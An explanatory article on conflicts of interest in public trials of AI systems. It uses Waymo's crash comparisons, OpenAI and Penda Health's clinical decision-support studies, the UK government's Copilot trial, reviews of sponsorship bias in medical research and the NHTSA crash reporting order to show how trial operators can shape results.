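# Conflicts of interest in public trials of AI: who runs them, who reports them and which results can be trusted

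## Who runs public AI trials, and what do they gain from a good result?

A public trial, or pilot, of an AI system is its use on real passengers, patients, citizens or public servants while its safety or value is still in doubt. Companies and public agencies have run such trials of driverless taxis, software that advises clinicians, and chatbots and writing assistants in government. The developer builds the system, the operator puts it to use, and the evaluator analyses the data and writes up the findings. A single organisation often has two or all three of these roles, and it usually stands to gain if the trial goes well.

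Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, publishes a regularly updated comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. By June 2026 the comparison covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo logs the miles, counts the crashes from reports it files itself, and chooses which kinds of crash and which human drivers to include in the comparison.

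Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested AI Consult, a tool that runs OpenAI's GPT-4o model over a clinician's notes during a visit and flags likely mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reported the results from 39,849 visits. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and writing, and selected the physicians who graded the clinicians' work. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked at OpenAI.

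The third case is a government trial. In late 2024 the Government Digital Service, a unit of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tested Microsoft's Copilot assistant with 20,000 public employees for three months. The unit then gathered the data and wrote the report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The department announced a target of £45 billion a year in productivity savings from better technology in the UK government's *Shake up of tech and AI usage across NHS*. This announcement came three weeks after the trial ended and more than four months before the report was published.

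All of this comes from the organisations' own publications. Nobody hid it.

### What a conflict of interest is

Someone who runs, analyses, reports or oversees a public trial has a conflict of interest if they have a financial, career or political stake in the result. The idea comes from professions such as medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* distinguishes a primary interest, such as sound research or the welfare of patients, from secondary ones, such as income, promotion and recognition. A conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgments about the primary one.

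By this definition, a conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. People accused of a conflict often reply that they would never let money sway them, or that critics should judge the work and ignore the money. The National Academies responds that a study involves many small judgments, and outsiders can rarely reconstruct the motives behind them. Most people who depend on a result cannot assess it themselves, and the experts who can may only do so after the damage is done. People can also be influenced without knowing it, so a sincere denial is weak evidence that they weren't. A conflict is therefore a reason to check a result, but it is not evidence that the result is wrong.

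Financial stakes are the easiest to see. Waymo sells rides and needs permits to sell more, OpenAI sells access to its models, and a trial result can move the share price of a listed company or its parent. A vendor can gain even from a trial that someone else evaluates. Microsoft's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks* copies the British government's press release almost word for word. Microsoft also hosted a webinar, *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI*, where it presented the findings with the Government Digital Service.

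People can have an institutional or career stake in a trial's result even if they don't sell the product. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which reports a second trial of AI Consult, had no OpenAI authors. The Gates Foundation funded the trial and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. But three of the 15 authors worked for Penda Health, and another, Bilal Mateen, is PATH's chief AI officer and is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). A finding that the tool does nothing for patients would be awkward for him. He and his co-authors nonetheless reported that it had not reduced treatment failure, so a conflict of interest does not necessarily lead to a biased result.

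A government has a political stake in a trial's result when it has announced a saving from the technology or built a flagship policy on it, even if no vendor influences anyone. If civil servants had written Microsoft's Copilot software themselves, the department would still have had its £45 billion target, and the unit that measured the time savings would still have belonged to that department. The unit also had an institutional stake, since ministers told Parliament, in UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), that a new AI adoption team inside the Government Digital Service would take the findings forward.

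Conflict-of-interest rules mostly concern money. The National Academies defends this on the practical grounds that money, though no more corrupting than ambition, is easier to measure and so to regulate fairly. The proper scope of the concept is disputed. Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, argues that the term has long had a clear meaning in law and public policy, and asks whether to narrow, keep or expand it. A money-only definition suits public trials badly, since a ministry could evaluate its own trial without counting as conflicted. But a definition that included every ambition would cover everyone who hoped the trial would work. It seems more useful to look for a specific stake in the trial, such as an announced saving, and then ask what part its holder plays in the trial.

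### Six roles in a trial

A public AI trial needs somebody to build the system, operate it, hold the data, analyse it, publish the findings and have the power to stop the trial. In the three opening cases, these roles were filled as follows.

| Role | Waymo's taxi service | AI Consult, 2025 study | UK Copilot trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the system | Waymo | OpenAI (model); Penda Health and its records vendor (tool) | Microsoft |
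| Operates it | Waymo | Penda Health | Twelve government organisations |
| Holds the data | Waymo; the US road safety regulator holds the crash reports | Penda Health, which gave researchers a copy without patient identifiers | Government Digital Service, with usage data from Microsoft's dashboard |
| Analyses | Waymo | Penda Health and OpenAI | Government Digital Service |
| Publishes | Waymo | Penda Health and OpenAI | Government Digital Service and ministers |
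| Can stop it | Waymo; the regulator, through its defect and recall powers | Penda Health | The departments and the Government Digital Service |

The regulator in the Waymo column is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its crash reporting order, Standing General Order 2021-01, requires companies to report certain crashes that involve driving automation. Outsiders can check some of Waymo's results. Waymo researchers published the company's method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and the company posts its mileage and the case numbers of its crashes so that others can repeat the calculations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own count from the federal crash reports. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than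 people* (2026) put Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, though the institute had to take the mileage from Waymo.

These roles often overlap in medicine too. Among 600 of the most-cited clinical trials published after 2018, 68% had industry funding, 59% had industry authors and 47% had industry analysts, according to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*. It matters which roles overlap, because a developer that only builds the system has little influence over the findings, while an organisation that holds the data decides what any other analyst can see.

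### Turning use into a result

A count of incidents means little without the exposure, the amount of use that produced them, such as miles driven, patients seen or questions answered. Dividing incidents by exposure gives a rate. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles, and its yearly count of injury crashes can rise while that rate falls because the fleet drives more.

The crash rates being compared also have to use the same unit. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. An analyst who counts crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for a taxi fleet would make an equally safe fleet look twice as dangerous.

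A benchmark is the performance of humans or an existing service that the evaluator compares with the AI system's rate. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 3.77 per million miles, the estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's own rate is 0.67, which is 82% lower.

Randomisation means deciding by chance who gets the AI system and who carries on as usual. In each Penda clinic, half the clinicians were randomly assigned AI Consult, so the keenest could not opt into the group that had it. Pre-registration means publishing a study's planned outcomes and analysis before anyone knows the results. Agweyu and colleagues registered their trial in the Pan-African Clinical Trials Registry. Readers can use this kind of entry to check whether a paper's main outcome is the one its researchers planned to measure.

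A self-reported outcome is one that participants supply about themselves. Copilot's saving of 26 minutes a day is self-reported. Staff picked a band, from less than five minutes to more than an hour, and the Government Digital Service averaged the midpoints. When the Department for Business and Trade evaluated Copilot, it also watched people do set tasks, partly because it was worried about bias in what they reported.

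Driverless operation means that the vehicle has no human driver. In supervised driving, a person sits ready to take over and can prevent crashes that the software alone would have had. Crashes and miles from the two therefore need to be counted separately. IIHS found 89 Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police, of which 64 happened in driverless operation. Dividing all 89 by the 50 million driverless miles would give a driverless crash rate that is 39% too high.

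### Where an interest can enter

People who run a trial can bias its result without saying anything false. Running a trial involves many choices between defensible options, and someone who hopes for a good result can choose the option that favours it each time, perhaps without noticing.

The choice of site and users can affect a trial's result. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo publishes figures for all its large cities, but a company that published only its Phoenix figures could mislead readers about its overall safety even if those figures were accurate. Users can also skew a result by choosing whether to take part. Of the 20,000 people with Copilot licences, 7,115 answered the survey, and those who liked the tool may have been more likely to reply.

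Waymo also chooses the benchmark, comparing its cars with all human drivers in the area, including drunk and drowsy ones. The company argues that this measures the change from the status quo, and that the public mileage data needed for a comparison with sober drivers or taxis do not exist. Both points are reasonable, but an alert driver in a new car would be a harder benchmark, and the reduction would presumably be smaller.

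The choice of outcome measure leaves even more room for a favorable result. In the 2025 study of AI Consult, physicians who graded the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. The tool is built to catch errors in the notes, so one would expect those to change first. There is also a good reason to measure them, because serious failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, Mateen told Michigan Public. But a study that measured only errors could not show whether patients got better.

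Next is the incident threshold, the severity above which an event counts. IIHS reviewed 736 crashes from several driverless car companies and judged only 22% serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police, so moving the threshold can change the total more than fourfold. Until a 2025 amendment, the crash reporting order hurt the companies by setting the threshold so low that even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot counted as a crash. At Penda, the operator set the threshold itself. Its own quality team reviewed the staff's safety reports and found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

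Results fluctuate as data come in, so an evaluator who checks every week and stops after a good one will sometimes find a benefit in a useless tool. Evaluators usually guard against this by deciding in advance when to stop, and Agweyu and colleagues stopped when they reached their planned sample size. The choice of when to start counting raises the same concern. Korom and colleagues based their main results on the seven weeks after an induction month. Penda fixed slow software during that month and began coaching clinicians to heed the alerts after it. Treatment errors fell by 12.7% in the main period. In the induction month they fell by 4.3%, too little to distinguish from no effect. Leaving out a month of early problems is defensible, and the researchers published both figures, so readers can judge which is closer to what another clinic would get.

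An organisation can also choose whether to publish, and in what order. American driverless car companies must report crashes but need not disclose their miles. Waymo discloses its miles voluntarily and the others do not, so IIHS had 50 police-reportable crashes from Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate. A company with a low crash rate has the most reason to disclose it. In the British case, ministers told Parliament on 2 June 2025 that a report with "eye-opening" findings and a "robust methodology" would follow "shortly". The report bears the same date, so the wait was brief, but anyone who read the statement first could not yet check the method.

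The UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, published that same day, tied the result to the £45 billion target and explained only in the notes at the end that the savings were participants' own estimates. It also equated the savings with giving 1,130 people a full year back, which assumes that all 20,000 licence holders saved as much time as the 7,115 who answered the survey.

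Universities do this as well. Several researchers on the second Kenyan trial work at the University of Birmingham, and the title of the university's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* accurately describes a secondary outcome but omits the main one. For the main outcome, treatment failure, Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease and noted that it was not statistically significant. The 23% is a fall in the odds of failure after adjustment for clinic and clinician. In the raw figures, treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (2.2% of patients) than without it (2.0%).

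## Do trials run by interested parties report better results?

In medicine, company-sponsored studies report better results on average. Researchers have compared thousands of them with studies that had other sponsors, but still disagree about the size of the difference and how much of it is bias.

### Drugs and devices

The usual starting point is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical research. They gathered 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the papers together cover more than 8,000 trials.

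Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (plausible range 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

The review has much less evidence on harms. Only four papers had data, and the plausible range for the ratio ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might be less likely than others to report reassuring results on harm, or almost three times as likely. The review is therefore of almost no help in judging whether sponsors make products look safer, as opposed to more effective.

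Lundh and colleagues also checked whether the studies' methods explained the more favourable results. Medical reviewers score a trial's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether patients were assigned to treatments at random, whether too many dropped out, and whether patients and staff were kept from knowing who received what (blinding). Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of these checks and better on blinding. Cochrane therefore attributes the more favourable results to biases that the standard checks miss, so a company trial that passes them all may still make the product look better than it is.

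*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the previous section's figures on 600 highly cited trials. Of the 409 trials with any industry funding, 89% reached a conclusion in favour of the sponsor's product. This figure has no comparison group, and trials may attract citations because they succeeded, so it can't show on its own whether industry funding makes favourable conclusions more likely.

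Comparisons within the 409 trials are more useful. When companies alone paid, 92% of trials favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% when they shared the cost with other funders. Trials with an industry author favoured the sponsor 92% of the time, compared with 79% for those without one. When every analyst worked for industry, the figure was 93%, compared with 87% for the rest, but that gap could be due to chance. Since nearly all the trials funded only by companies also had industry authors, these numbers can't show which role made the difference.

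Randomisation mattered too. Among the industry-funded trials, 98% of those without it favoured the sponsor, compared with 86% of the randomised ones.

Companies shared their trial plans more often than other funders did, but shared their data less often. They published the full protocol for 92% of the 303 trials they funded alone, compared with 72% of the other 297. But outsiders could already get the data they would need to redo the calculations for only one of the company trials, compared with 15 of the others.

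### Paying for a trial and controlling it

More recent work has found a smaller effect by comparing trials of the same medical question, which avoids comparing a company's trial of one drug with a university's trial of something else. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled 2,725 trials and found that commercially funded ones reported benefits about 5% larger, a difference that could be due to chance.

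Nejstgaard and her co-authors had also planned to separate studies that looked only at who paid for a trial from those that looked at whether the funder could influence it. Payment alone was not associated with exaggerated benefits. Where there was a high risk that the funder had influenced the trial, benefits were exaggerated by 12% on average, with a range of 3% to 21%. They want others to confirm this result, since it conflicts with some earlier findings.

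Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues assembled 4,936 trials for *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. Their preliminary estimate, based on about a fifth of them, is that commercial funding exaggerates benefits by 10%. More than a third of the trials did not report who had funded them.

These effects look small beside those in the Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, but that review counted how often results were favourable, while the later studies measured how large the reported benefit was. A large trial can detect a modest benefit that a small one would miss, and companies can afford large trials. In Siena and colleagues' sample, companies alone paid for 41% of the smallest third of trials and 55% of the rest. Some of the favourable results in the Cochrane review may therefore be correct findings that a smaller trial would have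 missed.

If control matters more than money, readers need to know what the funder did. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says that researchers who report a randomised trial should describe the funder's exact role in its design, conduct, analysis and reporting. OpenAI both paid for the first study of AI Consult and helped to analyse it, so that study is among those that need more caution.

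### Trials of medical AI

*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials, published from 2018 to late 2023, in which an AI system affected the care of real patients. The primary endpoint, the main outcome a trial sets out to measure, was favourable in 70 of them (81%). Most of the trials (63%) took place at a single centre, and the median trial had 359 patients.

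Companies had built the AI system in 47 of the trials and universities in 35. Han and colleagues did not report success rates for the two groups separately, so the overall 81% doesn't show whether a developer's involvement improves results. The builder of a system also doesn't necessarily run the trial. In gastroenterology, where three companies (Wision AI, Medtronic and Fujifilm) conducted 16 of the 37 trials, 78% had favourable results, compared with 84% in all other specialties. This comparison shows no sign that developers' involvement improves results, but it is very crude because companies also built many of the systems in the other specialties.

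No general review from 2025 or 2026 appears to separate trials by funder or developer, though narrower reviews of radiology or colonoscopy might. Even if the trials that Han and colleagues collected were separated this way, there would probably be too few to show a difference. If developers' trials had an advantage as large as the one Cochrane found, a comparison of 47 trials with 35 would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting it.

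Missing funding information also makes it hard to compare company-backed trials with independent ones. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a review of 66 randomised trials of AI in teaching, lists 19 with no funding statement and only three with an acknowledged contribution from a company. In diabetes prevention, there are few independent studies for comparison. Companies developed most of the tools covered in *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, and several of the studies had company funding or authors. The reviewers had to consider funding separately because their checklist for study quality did not include it.

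Poor reporting limits what anyone can learn from these trials, whoever ran them. Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, checked 41 trials against CONSORT-AI, a 2020 standard that lists 11 items researchers should report when they test an AI system. None reported all 11, and only 13 reported eight or more. The comparison is a little unfair, because 25 of the trials came out before 2021. But researchers seem to have changed their habits slowly. Han and colleagues found that only 12 of 63 trials published since the start of 2021 cited the standard.

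The most common omissions matter for safety. In 38 of the 41 trials, the researchers did not analyse the system's errors, and in 38 they did not assess what happened when its input data were poor or missing. Such a trial can show that doctors did better on average with the software, but not when the software fails or whom its failures hurt. Plana and colleagues judged the overall risk of bias to be high in seven trials, and in 19 they had at least some concern about how researchers measured the outcome.

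More than half the trials in the larger review measured diagnostic performance, such as how many polyps a doctor finds during a colonoscopy. Han and colleagues cite an analysis of 21 colonoscopy trials in which AI helped doctors find more polyps but did not significantly increase detection of the advanced growths that matter most. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (2026) similarly reports possible gains in intermediate steps of care but little evidence about outcomes for patients. University researchers and developers both choose such intermediate outcomes because they are cheaper and quicker to measure.

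### Spin

Researchers call it spin when authors present their findings as better than they are. A paper's numbers can be correct while its abstract, which is all many readers see, misleads them.

Yuan and Tan, in *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, looked for both problems in 423 medical AI studies from 2023. In 56% of the studies, the abstract's conclusions selectively focused on statistically significant results, and 24% recommended clinical use without validating the system on outside data in the same study. Some of the other signs they counted are weaker evidence. For example, they counted words such as "might" and "very" in an abstract as suggesting stronger findings than the data warranted, but an author may well write "might" out of ordinary caution.

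Yuan and Tan recorded each study's funding but did not compare results by funder in their summary. Researchers in other fields have made that comparison and found little sign that trials with company backing contain more spin. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* examined 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer, and found spin in 14 of the 22 that missed their main endpoint and 9 of the 46 that met it. After adjustment for this and other features, funding made no detectable difference to spin. In physiotherapy robots, a field closer to AI, *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* found that the amount of spin was unrelated to industry ties.

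Researchers can also switch outcomes, registering one main outcome and publishing another. According to *Selective outcome reporting across psychopharmacotherapy randomized controlled trials*, the odds of a mismatch were about five times higher in psychiatric drug trials without industry funding than in those with it. Only 21 of the 151 trials had a mismatch, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

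However, Cochrane found that conclusions matched results 17% less often in sponsored studies, based on six papers. The evidence as a whole suggests that almost everyone is tempted to present a disappointing result as better than it is.

### Why sponsored trials look better

A sponsor's trials could have better results for several reasons. The sponsor may design or run them in a biased way. It may compare its product with a weak rival, or publish only the trials that went well. It may also fund products that were already likely to work, in which case the results are favourable and correct.

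*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares randomised, double-blind trials that tested the same pairs of antidepressants or antipsychotics but had different funders. Wyeth, for example, paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, a competitor's drug, and Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them. It came out ahead in one of the three trials that had other funding.

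Both drugs are the same whoever pays, so neither a better product nor a weaker rival can explain a gap like this. Across all the trials Oostrom studied, a drug's measured advantage was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was involved, which is about half the average advantage of 0.35. She also found that companies funded trials of more effective drugs and chose weaker comparators. Both practices widen the gap in comparisons that don't hold the drugs constant, which is a reason not to attribute the Cochrane ratios entirely to bias.

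She then tested how much of the gap the trials' design explained. Differences in dose, length, size and the kinds of patients enrolled accounted for about 4% of it, with a wide margin of error. She could not observe every aspect of the design, such as how closely staff monitored the patients.

Selective publication explained much more of the gap. Trials were less likely to be published in a journal when a sponsored drug did badly, and this pattern was much weaker for drugs without a sponsor. Oostrom had data from 77 unpublished trials, but there were clearly many more, because her collection held results for only 23% of the 163 comparable antidepressant trials registered from 2006 to 2010. When she assumed that the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones she had and added them to the calculation, the gap shrank by about 50% in one version and 90% in another. The gap also narrowed after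 2005, when leading medical journals began to require pre-registration, although other transparency rules were introduced at about the same time.

How far this applies outside psychiatry is unclear. Depression trials rely on subjective ratings, which Oostrom notes leave more leeway than laboratory tests do. That may be why the gap she found looks larger than the 5% to 12% in the broader reviews, though the units also differ. In AI trials, a civil servant's estimate of minutes saved is more like these ratings than a count of crashes is.

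To run the same test on AI, researchers would need a system's developer and someone with no stake in it to each run a trial of the same version. If the developer's good results came only from having a good product, the independent trial should find the same benefit. If they came from choosing an easy benchmark, the gap should close once both trials used the same benchmark. If they came from a slanted analysis, an outsider who reanalyzed the raw data would find a smaller benefit.

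Selective publication is the hardest to rule out, because doing so requires a list of every trial started. Han and colleagues cite a count of 627 registered trials of AI health technology. Only nine had a publication that was easy to find, but an unknown number of the others were still running.

The two AI Consult studies come close to such a test, since OpenAI helped to analyse only the first. But they had different main outcomes, so the less impressive result of the second may have nothing to do with who ran it. Evaluators with no stake can also be hard to find. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) points out that in research on language AI, universities depend on companies for data and computing power.

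### Driverless cars and government AI

None of these percentages can be applied to driverless taxis or government chatbots. Reviewers would need many similar trials to produce equivalent figures for driverless cars, some run by companies and some by evaluators with no stake in the results, but there are few operators to compare.

The explanations apply to AI trials better than the numbers do. American driverless car companies can't easily hide a bad month, because the crash reporting order requires them to report crashes whatever the total. But selective publication can still occur across companies. If only the safest operator discloses how many miles its cars drive, driverless cars in general will look safer than they are.

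The worry about weak comparators applies to Waymo's human benchmark. The insurers' institute also found a large reduction in crashes, which is some evidence that the benefit does not depend on who did the analysis, although both analyses used Waymo's mileage. The institute's reduction was smaller than Waymo's, but the difference can't simply be attributed to sponsorship, because the institute counted police-reportable crashes and Waymo's figure covers injuries.

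Drug trials can keep patients from knowing whether a pill is real, but a civil servant testing an AI office assistant knows whether Copilot is on the screen and may expect it to help. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* judged 55 of its 66 trials to have a high or probably high risk of bias for this reason. Oostrom found her gap in trials where neither patients nor staff were supposed to know who had which drug, so there is no reason to expect less bias in trials where everyone knows.

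The medical reviews are least useful for judging trials run by governments. Cochrane compared trials sponsored by companies with all others, so publicly funded trials counted as independent. In Oostrom's data, nearly all the trials without a sponsor had government funding or academic authors. Treating government-funded trials as independent is reasonable when a health ministry pays for a trial of a drug it doesn't sell. It makes less sense when a department tests software that it has already promised will save money.

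## What counts as an incident, and who decides?

Every incident rate depends on a definition of an incident. For driverless cars in the United States, the regulator wrote the definition and the companies apply it to their own vehicles. Makers of medical AI have more discretion, and a department that runs a chatbot can usually decide for itself what counts as an incident.

### The federal crash reporting order

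NHTSA issued its crash reporting order in 2021 to help find safety defects. The order now names 106 companies and covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as Waymo's, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but a person must watch the road the whole time.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company's vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything, as when a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the car behind it swerves into a third car.

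The crash counts only if the system was engaged during it or in the 30 seconds before. Without that margin, the data would omit any crash in which the software handed back control a second before impact. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. NHTSA defends the 30 seconds in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) as an allowance for handovers and for drivers' confusion about who is driving. The rule matters most for driver assistance and supervised testing, since a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over.

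Companies must report a serious crash within five calendar days of learning of it. A crash counts as serious if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates in any vehicle, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, a crash also counts as serious if any vehicle has to be towed away.

Reports of less serious crashes are due by the 15th of the following month, but they are required only for automated driving systems. If a car using Level 2 assistance dents a parked car and nobody is hurt, its maker does not have to report the crash.

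### What changed in June 2025

The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and removed many minor crashes from the data. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, explains that the monthly reports previously covered every crash with automated driving engaged. Now they cover a crash only if the damage is reasonably expected to exceed $1,000, or if the company's vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object. Most of the crashes no longer covered are those in which another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi.

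NHTSA read thousands of reports and concluded that such minor collisions seldom help it find defects. That is plausible when a taxi is hit while waiting at a red light, since the crash reveals little about the taxi's software. But a taxi that stops where no human driver would may have caused the collision, and the agency acknowledges that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary. It says it still receives reports of severe crashes and can learn of others from complaints and the news.

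Others think the order covers too much. Writing as chief executive of Robo Shepherd, Marsh (2026) objected in *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01* that "crash" includes many events that manufacturers cannot influence. NHTSA kept the definition because a broad, objective one leaves companies fewer judgment calls. The $1,000 threshold leaves more to the company's judgment, since the company estimates the damage.

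The deadline for reporting the worst crashes was also extended to five days. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) had required companies to report serious crashes within one day. By the time of the third amendment, the one-day rule covered deaths, hospital treatment and crashes involving people outside cars, and companies had to update each report within ten days. Companies complained that they had to keep staff on call at weekends and that hurried reports were more likely to contain errors. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), the agency's own follow-up often began several days later, and most companies contact it directly about noteworthy crashes. The longer deadline therefore probably makes little difference to investigators, although companies that call early do so voluntarily. The carmakers' trade association asked for five business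 days, but the agency refused.

NHTSA also ended monthly nil reports, in which a company with no new crashes or updates had to confirm this. The change reduced paperwork but removed a small check, because a company can now conceal a crash without filing a false statement.

When a developer and an operator both know of a crash, only one of them now has to report it, unless the other has materially different information. The agency had found duplicate reports confusing and of little value. Still, comparing accounts of the same crash from companies with different interests could have been useful.

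NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319, although part of the fall comes from better estimates. At the agency's average labour cost of $126.29 an hour, the difference is worth about $1.5 million a year, or roughly $14,000 for each of the 110 companies it expects to report, which is little money for a robotaxi company. The better argument for the change is that the agency's analysts can spend more time on serious crashes.

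In 2026, some commenters wanted the order to cover more, including near misses and each fleet's mileage. NHTSA declined both because of the extra work for companies. It said the order provides early warning of defects and was never meant to support comparisons between companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also urges caution with such comparisons.

The order runs for three years from 24 April 2025, but federal agencies also need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect such information, and nobody has to answer a request that lacks it. OMB last granted a three-year approval in March 2023. In its first renewal notice, in March 2026, NHTSA asked to extend a current approval. By 26 May it was asking to reinstate a previous one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed. It is unclear whether OMB has agreed. Most of the 14 comments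 supported renewal. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

### One fleet, four totals

In this invented example, a fleet of driverless taxis drives a million miles and logs 20 contacts with other vehicles, people or objects. The table shows how many count under the order's rules before and after June 2025, and under two standards that researchers use: crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, and crashes in which an airbag inflated.

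| Contact (invented) | Logged | Old order | New order | Police-report standard | Airbag standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A touch that causes no damage or injury | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another driver bumps the stationary taxi; damage under $1,000 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxi scrapes a kerb or gate, with no other vehicle involved; under $1,000 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxi bumps a parked car; under $1,000 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
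| Another car sideswipes the taxi; $4,000 of damage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Taxi's mirror hits a cyclist, who is bruised but rides on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A car hits the taxi from behind; a passenger goes to hospital | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Collision at a junction; an airbag inflates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **20** | **18** | **10** | **4** | **1** |

The fleet's crash rate is 18, 10, 4 or 1 per million miles, depending on the standard. The reporting rules changed in June 2025, so if the fleet drove the same way before and after, its reported crashes would fall by 44%. A company could truthfully announce that fall, and few readers would know about the rule change.

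The new total also depends on repair estimates. If the company expected four of the eight bumps to cost more than $1,000, it would report 14 crashes instead of 10. The police-report standard also requires someone to judge what a reasonable person would do. In this log, that standard keeps 22% of the crashes that were reportable under the old order, the same share that the insurers' institute found when it sorted real reports.

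Whether an airbag inflated leaves little room for judgment, but crashes that inflate one are rare. A fleet that averages one such crash per million miles has about a 37% chance of having none in the next million, so a small trial can look perfect by luck. Counting minor crashes gives an answer sooner, but the count is easier to influence and is a weaker measure of serious harm.

Evaluators have to apply the same standard to the fleet and to the human benchmark. Human drivers don't report every scraped kerb. Comparing all 18 of this fleet's crashes with only the human crashes reported to police would make the fleet look 4.5 times as dangerous as counting only the four fleet crashes that were reported to police.

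### Crashes a company doesn't know about

A company's duty to report begins when it has notice of a crash. The order defines notice as information from any source and in any form, including a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it hasn't verified the facts. But it has no duty to look for crashes, and that mattered in two accidents in 2024.

Two fatal crashes involved BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. On 24 February, a Ford using it struck a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio and killed the driver. On 3 March, another struck two stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed two people. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major accidents, concluded that both drivers had relied too heavily on the automation (NTSB, 2026).

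Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when federal investigators asked it for details. It then reported both to NHTSA, as the order required.

The information had existed from the start. According to NTSB's investigation report, the San Antonio driver told police at the scene that BlueCruise was on. Ford's servers had received data from his car up to six seconds before impact, but Ford had designed its data programmes to evaluate BlueCruise, and they didn't transmit whether an airbag had inflated. In Philadelphia, the car automatically called the emergency services and sent crash data to Ford, but the data didn't show whether BlueCruise was active.

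Other carmakers' totals suggest that many crashes go unreported. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems, about 85% of the total. Ford reported 35, and nine carmakers reported fewer than 10 each. Tesla learned of 83% of its crashes from data that its cars sent automatically, while Ford learned of at most two that way. Tesla's system may also crash more often or get more use, but by 2023 more than half of new cars from the other large manufacturers had the necessary technology. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably misses some crashes.

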